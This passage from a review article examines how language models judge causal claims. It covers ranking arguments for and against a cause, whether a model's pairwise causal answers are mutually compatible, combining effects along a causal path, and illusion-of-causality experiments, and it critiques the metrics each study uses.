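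The score runs from 0 to 1, and random orders average 0.5. The intended order of the four facts about the football team is A, B, C, D. These facts form six pairs, four of which combine a fact that strengthens the causal claim with one that weakens it.

| Ranking | τ, whole list | τ, defeaters | τ, supporters | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
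| A, C, B, D | (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 |
| D, C, B, A | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The first two rankings have the same overall τ but contain different errors. One has the defeaters in the wrong order of strength, and the other places a supporter among the defeaters.

A third measure, the clustering score, reflects how well a ranking keeps arguments of the same kind together. It is 1 if all the defeaters are in one block and all the supporters in another, and it falls as the list switches between them more often. It ignores which block comes first, so the ranking D, C, B, A also scores 1.

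| Model | τ, supporters | τ, defeaters | τ, whole list | Position score | Clustering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.384 | 0.203 | 0.587 | 0.911 | 0.916 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.229 | 0.637 | 0.964 | 0.978 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.509 | 0.381 | 0.688 | 0.941 | 0.957 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.610 | 0.440 | 0.662 | 0.885 | 0.932 |
| Random order | −0.003 | 0.005 | −0.008 | 0.496 | 0.467 |

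The four models separated supporters from defeaters far better than they ordered the arguments on either side. GPT-4's position score of 0.911 and its τ of 0.203 among defeaters are on different scales, so the gap between them looks larger than it is. GPT-4 put 91% of the mixed pairs and 60% of the defeater pairs in the intended order, where guessing would give 50% for both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 72% of the defeater pairs and 80% of the supporter pairs.

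This weakness is hard to see in the overall τ. In a list of ten, 25 of the 45 pairs mix the two sides, so a model that separated the sides perfectly and then ordered each one at random would average 25/45 = 0.56. GPT-4 scored only slightly higher, at 0.587. The smallest models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, couldn't separate the sides, with position scores of 0.502 and 0.477.

Many of the stronger models' position errors probably came from ranking a whole list backwards, perhaps because the models misread which end of the ranking was which. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's position scores averaged 0.885, with a standard deviation of 0.286 across lists. That is close to the maximum of 0.319 for that average, which would require every list to score exactly 0 or 1. Its high clustering score fits this explanation too. Reversed lists would also have lowered the models' τ within each side, but the effect on GPT-4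 would be small. Even if reversed lists accounted for all of its position errors, correcting their order would raise its τ among defeaters only to about 0.25.

### Poor judgment or poor arguments?

The intended order is only the order the model was told to produce. If a model tries to write a stronger defeater but writes a weaker one, and later ranks it correctly, the correct ranking counts as an error. GPT-3.5's invalid defeaters show that such writing failures can happen, at least in older models.

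The arguments may also be too similar to rank. The extended version of *Nuance Matters* (2024) lists all the arguments for and against the claim that John's wish to leave the Democratic Party leads to his becoming a strong Republican. One supporting argument is that leaving a party could indicate a desire to join another, and another is that deciding to leave might show interest in an alternative group. It's hard to see why either should rank above the other. The defeaters include John running as a Democrat and John voting for Democrats. Each makes the effect very unlikely, which leaves little difference between them to rank.

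All four models in the table did better on supporters, possibly in part because of how the supporters are worded. Those in the same list range from "might imply" to "strongly indicates", so a model could put several of them in order by tone alone. The defeaters are mostly plain statements about what John does next.

People also have trouble with close cases. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (2026), a benchmark about the causes of real events, warns that candidate causes can be too similar in strength to distinguish consistently. Its annotators used only three levels: no causal relation, moderate and strong. *Nuance Matters* compares the models' rankings with a random order but not with people's rankings. If people reproduced the intended order and the model that wrote the list didn't, the model's judgment would be at fault. Having the model rank the same list twice would also help show whether its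 ranking is stable.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) does compare models with people, though on opinions rather than causes. It measured how well their ratings of the arguments for and against a position matched their own opinions. Every model's ratings matched its opinions less well than people's did, with o3-mini coming closest to the human result. This makes it more plausible that poor judgment explains part of the mismatch in causal rankings, but it doesn't show how much.

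The ranking prompt stated that five arguments supported the claim and five opposed it, which made the two sides easier to separate. It also required a ranking without any explanation, so the models could not compare the arguments in writing first. The position scores are therefore good evidence that the stronger models could tell whether an argument supported or opposed the claim, but the low τ within each side is much weaker evidence that they misjudged how strong the arguments were.

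### Token probabilities instead of a ranking

Cui and colleagues also tried to obtain the order without asking for it. They gave a model the cause, one argument and a linking word such as "therefore", then calculated how probable the model found the effect as the next piece of text:

strength = p(first token) × p(second token) × … × p(last token)

The method ranks the argument that makes the effect most probable as the strongest support. It needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so the test covered only the ten open models.

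Ranking arguments by sentence probability helped some weak models and harmed the best one. With "hence" as the linking word, LLaMA2 7B's τ for the whole list rose from about zero to 0.285, while LLaMA3 70B's fell from 0.586 to 0.296. All ten models scored between 0.20 and 0.31, whereas their scores with the ranking prompt had ranged from about zero to 0.59. LLaMA2 7B apparently had some information about the arguments that it couldn't express as a ranking. But the probability of a sentence also depends on its wording, which may be why the larger model gained nothing. The linking word also affected the scores, and LLaMA3 70B reached only 0.176 with "because". When only the strengthening or only the weakening arguments were ranked, no model exceeded 0.19 with any linking word, so the method did not solve the problem of judging how strong an argument is.

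Token probabilities may still be useful when combined with a prompt. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) used both to decide which arguments in a debate attack each other. Attacks between arguments by the same author are probably mistakes, and they made up 7.2% of the attacks this method found, compared with 17.8% for prompting alone.

### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the ranking experiment on newer models. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) reports a related test of nine models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini. The test uses made-up words, and it replaces causal claims with general rules that have exceptions. For example, a conversation might state that things of one kind normally have a property, then introduce an exception. A program works out the right answer after every new fact, so badly written arguments can't explain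 the errors.

A model can correctly label a fact as weakening a conclusion and still not change its answer. After each new fact, the model judges whether the conclusion holds and whether the fact strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect. When a new fact defeated a conclusion GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model labelled the fact as weakening 95.4% of the time but gave the right new answer only 20.3% of the time. GPT-5.1 gave the right new answer 3.5% of the time.

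Even the labels depended on the order of the questions. Gemma 4 31B identified 97.0% of the weakening facts when the question about them came second, but 26.4% when it came first.

Reasoning before answering helped one model, Qwen3 32B. Its accuracy without reasoning was 67 percentage points higher after supporting facts than after defeating ones, and the gap shrank to less than one point when it reasoned first. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, and its gap was 67 points.

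Every argument in the ranking experiment was supposed to bear on the claim, but real evidence may be irrelevant. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) has 49 pairs of questions for this problem. In each pair, the same sentence of evidence bears on one causal claim but not the other. In one part of the test by Sadhu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of the irrelevant facts, and GPT-5.1 after fewer than 1%.

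Facts can also interact. For example, if a new sponsor replaced the money that the football officials wasted, the waste would no longer weaken the causal claim. *Nuance Matters* avoids this problem by assuming that only one argument applies at a time. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of formal arguments with conflicting and revisable information, found that models could recover large parts of an argument's structure without solving the whole task, and that they became less reliable when the structures interacted.

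## Do a model's separate causal judgments fit together?

Suppose someone asks a model three questions about countries, and it answers that higher literacy raises incomes, that higher incomes make people happier, and that literacy has no effect on happiness. Each answer sounds reasonable alone and would be hard to check by experiment. But if the first two are true, teaching more people to read should make them happier, so the three answers are incoherent. A reader can tell this without knowing which of them is wrong.

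Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, used this idea to test algorithms that infer causal graphs from data. They compared the graphs an algorithm produced for different subsets of the same variables and looked for graphs that could not all be true. Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, applied the same idea to claims about pairs of variables, the form in which researchers usually question language models.

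### Rules for yes-or-no claims

For every pair of variables, the model has to judge whether one causes the other, and if so which, and whether there is confounding between them. Jahn and Janzing draw a single-headed arrow for each causal effect and a double-headed arrow for each case of confounding.

The single-headed arrows represent total effects, not direct ones, because a question about two variables mentions no others. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023) prove in *Causal Order* that even if an expert who knew every cause and effect answered a question about every pair, the answers would give the right causal order but add a false direct arrow wherever one variable affects another only through other variables. A chain of six variables would have five true arrows and ten false ones.

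Jahn and Janzing give three conditions for a set of pairwise answers to be coherent:

- **No loops.** Following the causal arrows never leads back to the starting point.
- **Transitive closure.** If causal arrows lead from A to C through other variables, there is also an arrow from A to C.
- **Marked confounding.** If a confounding path connects two variables, there is also a double-headed arrow between them. A confounding path has an arrowhead at each end and no collider along the way, as in yellow fingers ← smoking → lung cancer.

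The incompatibility score is the smallest number of arrows, of either kind, that must be added or deleted to meet all three conditions. The answers about literacy, income and happiness score 1, because deleting either of the two causal arrows removes the contradiction. Finding the smallest number is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Jahn and Janzing therefore use an approximation that first breaks the loops, then repairs transitivity, and then the confounding marks. It can overestimate the score but never underestimates it, so a count of zero means that the exact score is also zero.

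Loops are common when a model judges one pair at a time. To reduce them, Vashishtha and colleagues added a third variable to each question and told the model to avoid loops among the three. Each pair appeared in several triplets, so they settled its direction by a vote among the model's answers. With this method, the small models Phi-3 and Llama 3 8B produced more accurate causal orders than GPT-4 did with questions about pairs. Many studies don't check for loops. For instance, Kumar and colleagues used pairwise questions that didn't rule them out.

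### True claims that break the rules

A set of claims can break these rules and still be true. Exercise makes people eat more, and eating more makes them gain weight, but exercise could leave their weight unchanged because it also burns energy. Suppose exercise raises food intake by 0.5 units, each unit of food adds 0.4 units of weight, and exercise directly removes 0.2 units of weight. The total effect of exercise on weight is then 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.

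Jahn and Janzing exclude such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that two variables are independent only if the structure of the causal graph makes them so, not because the effects of separate paths cancel. Exact cancellation is unlikely in most systems but normal in systems that regulate themselves. For example, cold weather cools a house but also makes the thermostat turn up the heating, so the indoor temperature may hardly change.

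Weak links are probably a more common problem. *Causal Parrots* (2023), an early critique of causal reasoning in language models, asked GPT-4 whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-4 said yes, but added that this link might be weaker than either of the other two. That is right if there is no other route from A to C, because the ΔP between A and C is then the product of the ΔPs of the two links. *Com²* (2025), a benchmark of commonsense reasoning, includes chains that fail because A's influence on B is too small for B to cause C. For example, a single cigarette leaves some tar in the lungs, and tar in the lungs causes cancer, but one cigarette is very unlikely to cause cancer. Other chains fail because the two links would not occur in the same situation.

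Jahn and Janzing told models to report an effect only if an intervention would "significantly" change the outcome, and to report confounding only if it explained most of the correlation. A model that follows these instructions can report two strong links but leave out the weaker effect that they produce together, and the score counts this omission as a contradiction.

The confounding condition is also flawed, because it can mark correct answers as contradictory. Suppose literacy affects happiness only by raising incomes. The correct answers are then three causal arrows (literacy → income, income → happiness and literacy → happiness) and no confounding. But income ← literacy → happiness has an arrowhead at each end and no collider, so the condition requires a double-headed arrow between income and happiness, even though nothing confounds them when literacy affects happiness only through income.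 The correct answers therefore score 1, the same as the contradictory set. The paper's proof joins the two routes from literacy into one path without ruling out that they overlap.

The condition is sound when neither variable causes the other, as with yellow fingers and lung cancer. When one does cause the other, yes-or-no answers about pairs don't show whether the common cause has a separate route to the effect, so some of the contradictions included in the score may not be real.

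Models can learn transitivity as a formal rule fairly easily. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) trained a small model on chains of up to six made-up names, with statements such as "kT causes t4d". On chains of 7 to 12 names, the model was at least as accurate as GPT-4. But those questions contain the whole chain, whereas a model asked about a single pair has to identify the relevant earlier answers without help.

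### Why numerical claims never quite contradict each other

If the model gives numbers instead of yes or no, the contradiction about literacy disappears. Suppose three variables have the causal order 1, 2, 3, and the model claims a total effect for each pair. The total effect of 1 on 3 is the direct effect plus the effect through 2. Jahn and Janzing rearrange this to find the direct effect that the three claims imply:

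direct effect of 1 on 3 = (total effect of 1 on 3) − (effect of 1 on 2) × (effect of 2 on 3)

This gives an answer for any three numbers. If literacy raises income by 0.5, income raises happiness by 0.5, and literacy has a total effect of zero on happiness, then literacy must have a direct effect of 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. Literacy would have to make people less happy in some other way, by exactly enough to cancel the benefit of their higher incomes, which is strange but not contradictory.

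Jahn and Janzing prove that the same is true for any number of variables. As long as all the claimed effects follow one causal order, exactly one linear model fits the data and has those total effects. (If the matrix *A* holds the total effects, with ones on its diagonal, the direct effects are *I* − *A*⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix.) Because such a model always exists under this condition, the test of the claims is whether the model is plausible.

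Jahn and Janzing judge plausibility by how much hidden confounding the joint model needs. Someone who looks only at income and happiness can't see literacy, so any correlation that literacy produces between them looks like hidden confounding. A model that includes literacy can explain that correlation. The joint model should therefore need less hidden confounding than the separate pairs. If it needs more, at least one of the claims is probably wrong.

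To calculate the score, first rescale every variable to have a standard deviation of 1, so that effects and correlations are on the same scale. Each pair then has two gaps:

- pair gap = correlation − claimed total effect
- joint gap = correlation − claimed total effect − correlation due to common causes in the model

The compatibility score adds up the differences between their squares:

compatibility score = sum over all pairs of (pair gap)² − (joint gap)²

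In Jahn and Janzing's example, the correlations between three variables and the claimed effects are all 0.5. Each pair gap is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the claims seem to explain every correlation. In the joint model, the direct effect of 1 on 3 is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. As a common cause of 2 and 3, variable 1 therefore produces a correlation of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 between them. But the claimed effect of 2 on 3 already accounts for their whole correlation. The joint gap is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.125 = −0.125, which would require a hidden confounder that pushes 2 and 3 in opposite directions. No variable comes before 1, so the other two pairs add nothing to the score, which is 0 − 0.125² ≈ −0.016.

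Here is what happens if only the claimed effect of 2 on 3 changes:

| Claimed effect of 2 on 3 | Implied direct effect of 1 on 3 | Pair gap for 2 and 3 | Joint gap for 2 and 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.016 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | +0.028 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.188 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | +1.25 |

With an effect of 1/3, the joint model explains all three correlations without hidden confounding, so this is the true value if there are no hidden common causes. A claim of zero scores almost seven times as high, and a claim of −1 scores highest because it leaves a large pair gap that the joint model can easily improve on. All four claims fit the data once we allow for hidden confounders, so a higher score doesn't identify the true claim. Jahn and Janzing treat a negative score as evidence against a set of claims and a positive score as inconclusive.

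A negative score doesn't prove an error either. True claims about a single pair lower the score whenever hidden confounding works against the common causes in the model and is more than half as strong as they are. Jahn and Janzing prove that true claims have a positive score on average across random linear models in which positive and negative effects balance out. In their simulations, most sets of true claims had positive scores, and the share with positive scores fell steadily as the researchers added larger errors. The score distinguished true claims from false ones better with more variables and more arrows. Fewer than 100 data points were enough to get its sign right more than 90% of the time.

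### Seven development indicators

Jahn and Janzing then tested ten models, most of them from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking, Mistral Large 3 and gpt-oss-120b. The questions covered seven country-level statistics from the Gapminder Foundation: population density, literacy, daily income, access to sanitation, smoking, happiness and life expectancy. Each model received a description of the variables and a table of their correlations. For the numerical test, it chose a causal order and then estimated the total effect for each of the 21 pairs of variables. The researchers repeated this 15 times per model.

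Many of the models had negative average scores. More capable models tended to score higher, but random numbers centred on zero, with the same variance as the models' answers, also had a positive average.

With three variables, normally distributed random effects have a positive average score whenever their standard deviation is below about 0.58, whatever the correlations are. Claims unrelated to the data can therefore score above zero, so the scores don't show that the random numbers were closer to the truth, and the ranking of the models isn't a ranking of their accuracy.

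The negative scores are more informative. A model can get one by reporting each correlation as if it were a causal effect. Every pair gap is then zero, so the score can't be positive. In the Gapminder data, population density has a correlation of 0.708 with income and 0.078 with happiness, and income has a correlation of 0.745 with happiness. If a model gave these numbers as the effects, with density first and happiness last in the causal order, the implied direct effect of density on happiness would be 0.078 − 0.708 × 0.745 = −0.45. Density would have to make people much less happy, almost cancelling the benefit of the higher incomes it supposedly brings. The score for these three variables would be −0.10. The models were given the correlations and may have relied on them too much, but Jahn and Janzing didn't test this explanation.

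For the yes-or-no test, the researchers asked each model about all 21 pairs ten times, in random order and without a fixed causal order, so loops were possible. Only one set of answers had an incompatibility score of zero, and it had a causal arrow and a confounding mark for every pair. Such a set can break the rules only by containing a loop, and it is uninformative because it rules out almost nothing. Gemma 3 27B gave complete or almost complete graphs in every run, despite an instruction in the prompt to be conservative about confounding.

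Jahn and Janzing therefore also looked separately at graphs with at most two-thirds of the possible arrows. Here too, more capable models tended to give less incompatible answers. The lowest score was 4, for a graph from Claude Opus (the paper gives the version as 4.5 in one place and 4.6 in another) with 11 causal arrows and 14 confounding marks. The scoring can produce false alarms, so a score of 4 doesn't mean the model made four mistakes.

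Studies of other kinds of relations show that a model's judgments can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) uses a similar score for time, space and family relations: the share of links that someone would have to remove to eliminate all loops. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on the order of events in stories. DeepSeek's answers were almost free of contradictions, but 24.7% were wrong.

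In that study, a program changed the models' answers to make them consistent, but only 22% to 55% of the changes, depending on the model, turned a wrong answer into a right one. The smallest set of edits that makes causal claims coherent may be wrong just as often. For example, deleting a true arrow would make the literacy example coherent.

A model's causal claims can also conflict with its claims about time. If one answer is that a storm caused a flood and another is that the flood was over before the storm began, at least one is wrong. *Improving Large Language Models in Event Relation Logical Prediction* (2023) uses 11 rules to find conflicts like this in models' answers, including the rule that a cause must come before its effect or overlap with it. The researchers also gave the model the relevant rules in the prompt.

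### Combining effects along a path

The development indicators tested what models believe about the world. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük et al., 2025) instead gave models all the facts they needed and tested whether they combined causal effects correctly, an ability it calls compositional causal reasoning.

They measured effects by the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which is the probability that the effect would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. If the cause never prevents the effect, the PNS equals the ΔP that a randomized experiment would find. It multiplies along a path if every route from X to Y passes through C and there is no hidden confounding:

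PNS(X → Y) = PNS(X → C) × PNS(C → Y)

If some route avoids C, the product leaves out part of the effect.

The main task was a word problem about a party where eight people receive candies. Xinyu is happy if she gets at least seven. Each of the others is happy if they get at least seven or if certain other guests are happy:

- Ara and Becca: if Xinyu is happy
- Celine: if Xinyu, Ara or Becca is happy
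- Daphne: if Celine is happy
- Emma: if Daphne is happy
- Fox: if Daphne or Emma is happy
- Yasmin: if Emma or Fox is happy

Suppose each person has a 40% chance of getting enough candies. Xinyu's happiness makes a difference to Celine's only if Ara, Becca and Celine all get too few, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Celine's happiness makes a difference to Daphne's with probability 0.6. Daphne's happiness makes a difference to Yasmin's only if Emma, Fox and Yasmin all get too few, again with probability 0.216. The product is 0.216 × 0.6 × 0.216 = 0.028. The direct calculation gives the same result, because Xinyu's happiness makes a difference to Yasmin's only if all seven other guests get too few, and 0.6⁷ = 0.028.

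Maasch and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions about particular parties instead of asking for these probabilities. For example, they asked whether Celine is happy, and whether she would be happy if Xinyu were happy regardless of the candies. They then calculated the PNS implied by a model's answers for 1,000 sets of candy numbers. They resampled the answers to get 1,000 estimates of each PNS, and counted the model as right if at least 90% of the estimates were within 10% of the true value.

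They called accurate answers valid and coherent answers consistent. Here is an invented example in which the true values are 0.4 for A → B, 0.4 for B → C and 0.16 for A → C:

| A → B | B → C | Product | Model's own value for A → C | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | valid and consistent |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.40 | valid product, but inconsistent |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | invalid, but consistent |
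| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.20 | invalid and inconsistent |

Of the seven models, all from 2023 and 2024, only OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was both valid and consistent. The four Llama models and Phi-3 Mini were neither valid nor consistent, and the same was true of GPT-4o when it received only the question.

GPT-4o improved greatly when the prompt included two worked examples with written-out reasoning. When its estimates of shorter effects were then multiplied together, on average more than 95% of the products were within 10% of the truth, but none of its direct estimates for the whole path from Xinyu to Yasmin were that close.

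Part of that gap may come from how the researchers measured errors. The effect along the whole path is small, so a few mistakes make a large relative difference. With the numbers above, wrong answers for 1% of the parties could change the effect of Xinyu on Celine by about 5% of its value, but the effect of Xinyu on Yasmin by more than a third.

GPT-4o's written reasoning does contain errors, though. In one response, it stated that Celine was happy and that Daphne's happiness depended on Celine's, then concluded that Daphne was unhappy. In another, it left out Fox as a cause of Yasmin's happiness. It also sometimes worked back through part of the chain and ignored the rest. Llama 2 had trouble with the numbers, and in one case it treated 10 candies as fewer than 7. For most models, the average error grew with the number of people between the cause and the effect.

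o1 solved this task, so the task is too easy for the strongest current models. On the project page for *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, the researchers provide a program that generates new problems, including some about medical notes, and advise testing newer reasoning models on larger graphs. Generated problems can still contain patterns that give away the answers. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found such patterns in CLadder, another generator of causal questions.

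## Do ratings follow the evidence, and do they err as people's do?

A model's causal judgments can be consistent with each other and still barely reflect the data. Similarly, a person convinced that a drug works can give coherent answers about it even after reading records of patients who did just as well without it. Psychologists call this mistaken belief the illusion of causality. In the usual experiment, people learn, one patient at a time, who took a drug and who recovered, then rate how well the drug works.

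### A drug that makes no difference

Carro and colleagues adapted this experiment for GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They generated 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, each with a ΔP of zero. These are the counts from one list of 32 patients:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | 13 | 13 |
| Did not take it | 3 | 3 |

Half of the patients in each row recovered, so ΔP = 13/26 − 3/6 = 0. (The paper's summary of this list puts the recovery rate at 80% in both groups, which doesn't match the list, but the difference is zero either way.)

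The treatments included paracetamol, acupuncture and invented drugs such as "Glimber", for a disorder called "Drizzlemorn". The prompt cast the model as a doctor or medical researcher and asked how effective the treatment was, from 0 (non-effective) to 100 (totally effective), with 50 labelled "quite effective". The model had to reply with a number and nothing else. Each model rated every list ten times at a temperature of 1:

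| Model | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 75 | 11.4 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 50 | 19.7 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 50 | 23.7 | 20.5% |

The paper also gives Gemini's median as 45. In an earlier version of the study, Carro and colleagues used a single answer per list. Zeros were more common in that version, at 12.1% for Claude and 28.5% for Gemini, but GPT-4o mini still never gave one.

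The invented and unnamed treatments got ratings at least as high as the real ones, so knowledge of real medicines can't account for these ratings. Such knowledge could explain a high rating for paracetamol, which does reduce fever, if the records didn't change that belief.

Carro and colleagues count any rating above zero as a sign of the illusion. They say their results support the view that language models reproduce causal language without understanding causation.

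### Is zero the right answer?

ΔP is zero for the patients on the list, but the question was about the drug's effect in general. Only six of the 32 patients went without the drug, too few to tell us much about how many would have recovered anyway. The drug might help somewhat, and the six untreated patients might have matched the treated patients' recovery rate by luck.

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings with a calculation that takes this uncertainty into account. The calculation averages every possible strength of the cause, weighting each by how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. If all strengths from 0 to 1 were equally plausible beforehand, and the drug can't do harm, the result for the 32 patients is about 22 out of 100. For 200 patients, with 40 recoveries among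 the 100 in each group, it is about 8. The result is never exactly zero, because it averages zero with positive numbers. Someone who already suspected that the drug was useless would get a lower result.

So a careful reader of the 32-patient list could answer 20 without any illusion. Gemini's average of 33 therefore seems much weaker evidence of an illusion, but this doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's 76.

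The ratings may also be responses to a different question. In the 32-patient list, half of the treated patients recovered, so a rating of 50 could be that recovery rate, the chance of the effect given the cause. It could also mean "quite effective", or be a way to avoid committing to either side.

The scale doesn't allow "cannot tell", but that would also be a defensible answer because confounding could hide a real effect. If sicker patients were more likely to get the drug, the drug could help them and still leave them no better off than the rest. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes people who reason in a similar way. By assuming an additional mechanism, they could go on believing in a positive effect when the data showed no relationship.

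The largest gap in Carro and colleagues' experiment is that the treatment never worked. Their data therefore can't distinguish a model that gives 75 to a useless drug and 95 to a good one from a model that gives 75 to both. The first model overrates the useless drug but responds to the evidence, while the second ignores the evidence.

The study also didn't include people, and Carro and colleagues consider the methods of existing experiments with people too different for a fair comparison. They also suggest that models may avoid the ends of a scale, where the only answer counted as correct was. The order of the patients may also have affected the ratings, because the 32-patient list begins with all 13 patients who took the medicine and recovered and ends with the 13 who took it and didn't recover.

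The earlier version of the study has a second task with similar problems. It presents a superstition, such as the belief that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, along with two invented testimonies. In one, the bad luck seems to start before the mirror breaks, and the other points to a more ordinary cause. The models rated how likely the outcome was given the supposed cause, with averages of 57 for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. But people who break mirrors sometimes have bad luck anyway, so the right answer is above zero.

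### Tests that vary the evidence

Zhu and Griffiths did vary the contingency. They told GPT-4 how many DNA fragments had a gene switched on, among 8, 16 or 32 fragments exposed to a protein and 8, 16 or 32 that were not. The counts ranged from none of the fragments to all of them. The main question was:

- Suppose the gene is off in 100 fragments. If all of them were exposed to the protein, in how many would it turn on?

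This is close to a plain-language definition of causal power. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.85 with the calculation described above when it assumed that all strengths were equally plausible beforehand. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlation was 0.72. The answers were therefore far from constant, but they typically differed from the calculation by 20 to 25 points.

Part of that difference came from GPT-4's own expectations about causes. To measure them, Zhu and Griffiths turned each answer into the next question:

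1. GPT-4 saw counts for 16 exposed and 16 unexposed fragments.
2. It estimated the background rate and the strength of the protein.
3. A program simulated new counts from those estimates.
4. GPT-4 saw the new counts, and the cycle repeated, 12 times in all.

With each round the original data mattered less, until the answers mostly reflected what GPT-4 expected before seeing any data. In 100 such chains, GPT-4's expectations looked similar to those earlier researchers using the same method had found in people. Including them in the calculation raised the correlations to 0.86 and 0.79.

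In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and compared them with 100 people per task. In one task, participants read 26 statements about members of one animal community and 13 about members of another. The share of favourable statements was 69% for both (18 of 26 and 9 of 13), so community membership did not predict behaviour. Participants then chose a teammate from one of the two. A second task used the same design with two companies and an investment. In the third, participants read about events that might be connected, such as a surge in a coworker's emails before a promotion decision, and rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain".

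| Task | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller community | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the smaller company | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Rated the connection (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

Mai and colleagues interpret the choices as a stronger illusion in models than in people. But participants had to choose, and they had good reason to prefer the larger community because the evidence that its members behave well is stronger. If every rate of good behaviour was equally plausible beforehand, the best estimate is 19/28 = 67.9% for the larger community and 10/15 = 66.7% for the smaller, so someone who always went with the higher estimate would always choose the larger. The models may simply have been more consistent than people in choosing between two nearly equal options.

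The ratings of ambiguous events are harder to explain away, and they come with a control that the drug experiment lacked. Mai and colleagues also wrote versions with evidence against a connection, in which the promotion decision came before the emails, and versions with direct evidence for one. GPT-5.2's average rating was 2.55 with the contrary evidence, 6.24 with the ambiguous evidence and 6.98 with the direct evidence. GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B ranked the three versions in the same order. GPT-5.2 clearly responded to the evidence, but it rated ambiguous evidence almost as high as direct evidence. Across the models, step-by-step reasoning reduced the excess over the human average from 24% to 11%.

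Models can also collect the evidence themselves. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults and six models a machine and four objects. Some of the objects could turn the machine on, either individually (the OR rule) or only together (the AND rule). Participants tested any combinations they liked, then identified the objects that could turn it on and the rule. The 16 possible sets of objects and two rules gave 32 hypotheses.

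| | Fully correct, OR rule | Fully correct, AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

The AND rule is harder because no object has an effect alone, so participants have to find the right combination before they see any effect. Earlier experiments had found that adults tend to assume an OR rule. The models also had difficulty with the AND rule, most of them more than people did, but GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. Because the machine always followed its rule, the task tests logical elimination more than judgments of causal strength.

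### The same link in a chain and beside a second effect

A rating should change with the evidence but not with irrelevant context. In *Chain Versus Common Cause* (2024), Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues asked about 320 people how likely it is that more loan defaults lead to more inflation. One group read only about that link. Another read about it as part of a chain, in which high interest rates lead to loan defaults, which lead to inflation. A third read about a common cause, in which loan defaults separately lead to inflation and to something else. The study also used two other stories, one about aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

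The extra variable should make no difference. Suppose inflation follows in 60% of cases where defaults rise and 20% of cases where they don't. In the chain, interest rates affect inflation only through defaults, so once we know that defaults have risen, the chance of inflation is 60%, whatever caused the rise. In the common-cause version, the second effect of the defaults doesn't influence inflation, so the chance is still 60%.

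People nevertheless rated the link 8.7 points higher in the chain than beside a second effect, and 7.5 points higher than on its own. They may have seen the middle event as the mechanism through which the first cause works, and trusted the link more for that reason. The evidence for this bias is mixed. Both differences are statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.01, but the paper also reports Bayes factors of 0.71 and 0.86. Because both are below 1, the data fit the hypothesis of no difference slightly better.

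GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous Supreme Control answered the same questions at temperatures from 0 to 2. On average, they rated the causal link 67.6 when it was part of a chain, 64.9 when the cause had a second effect, and 55.1 when the link appeared alone. Keshmirian and colleagues describe this as a bias like the human one. But adding a second effect raised the models' ratings by almost ten points and made no difference to people's. Much of the models' bias therefore seems to come from the mention of any third variable, with only 2.7 points coming from the chain itself.

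At a temperature of zero, GPT-4 showed no difference between the chain and the common cause. The difference appeared as the temperature rose, and above 1.0 all three models were closest to the human results. A temperature of zero can hide this kind of bias. If 70 is the most probable answer in both versions, the model gives 70 both times, even if 80 is a close second in only one.

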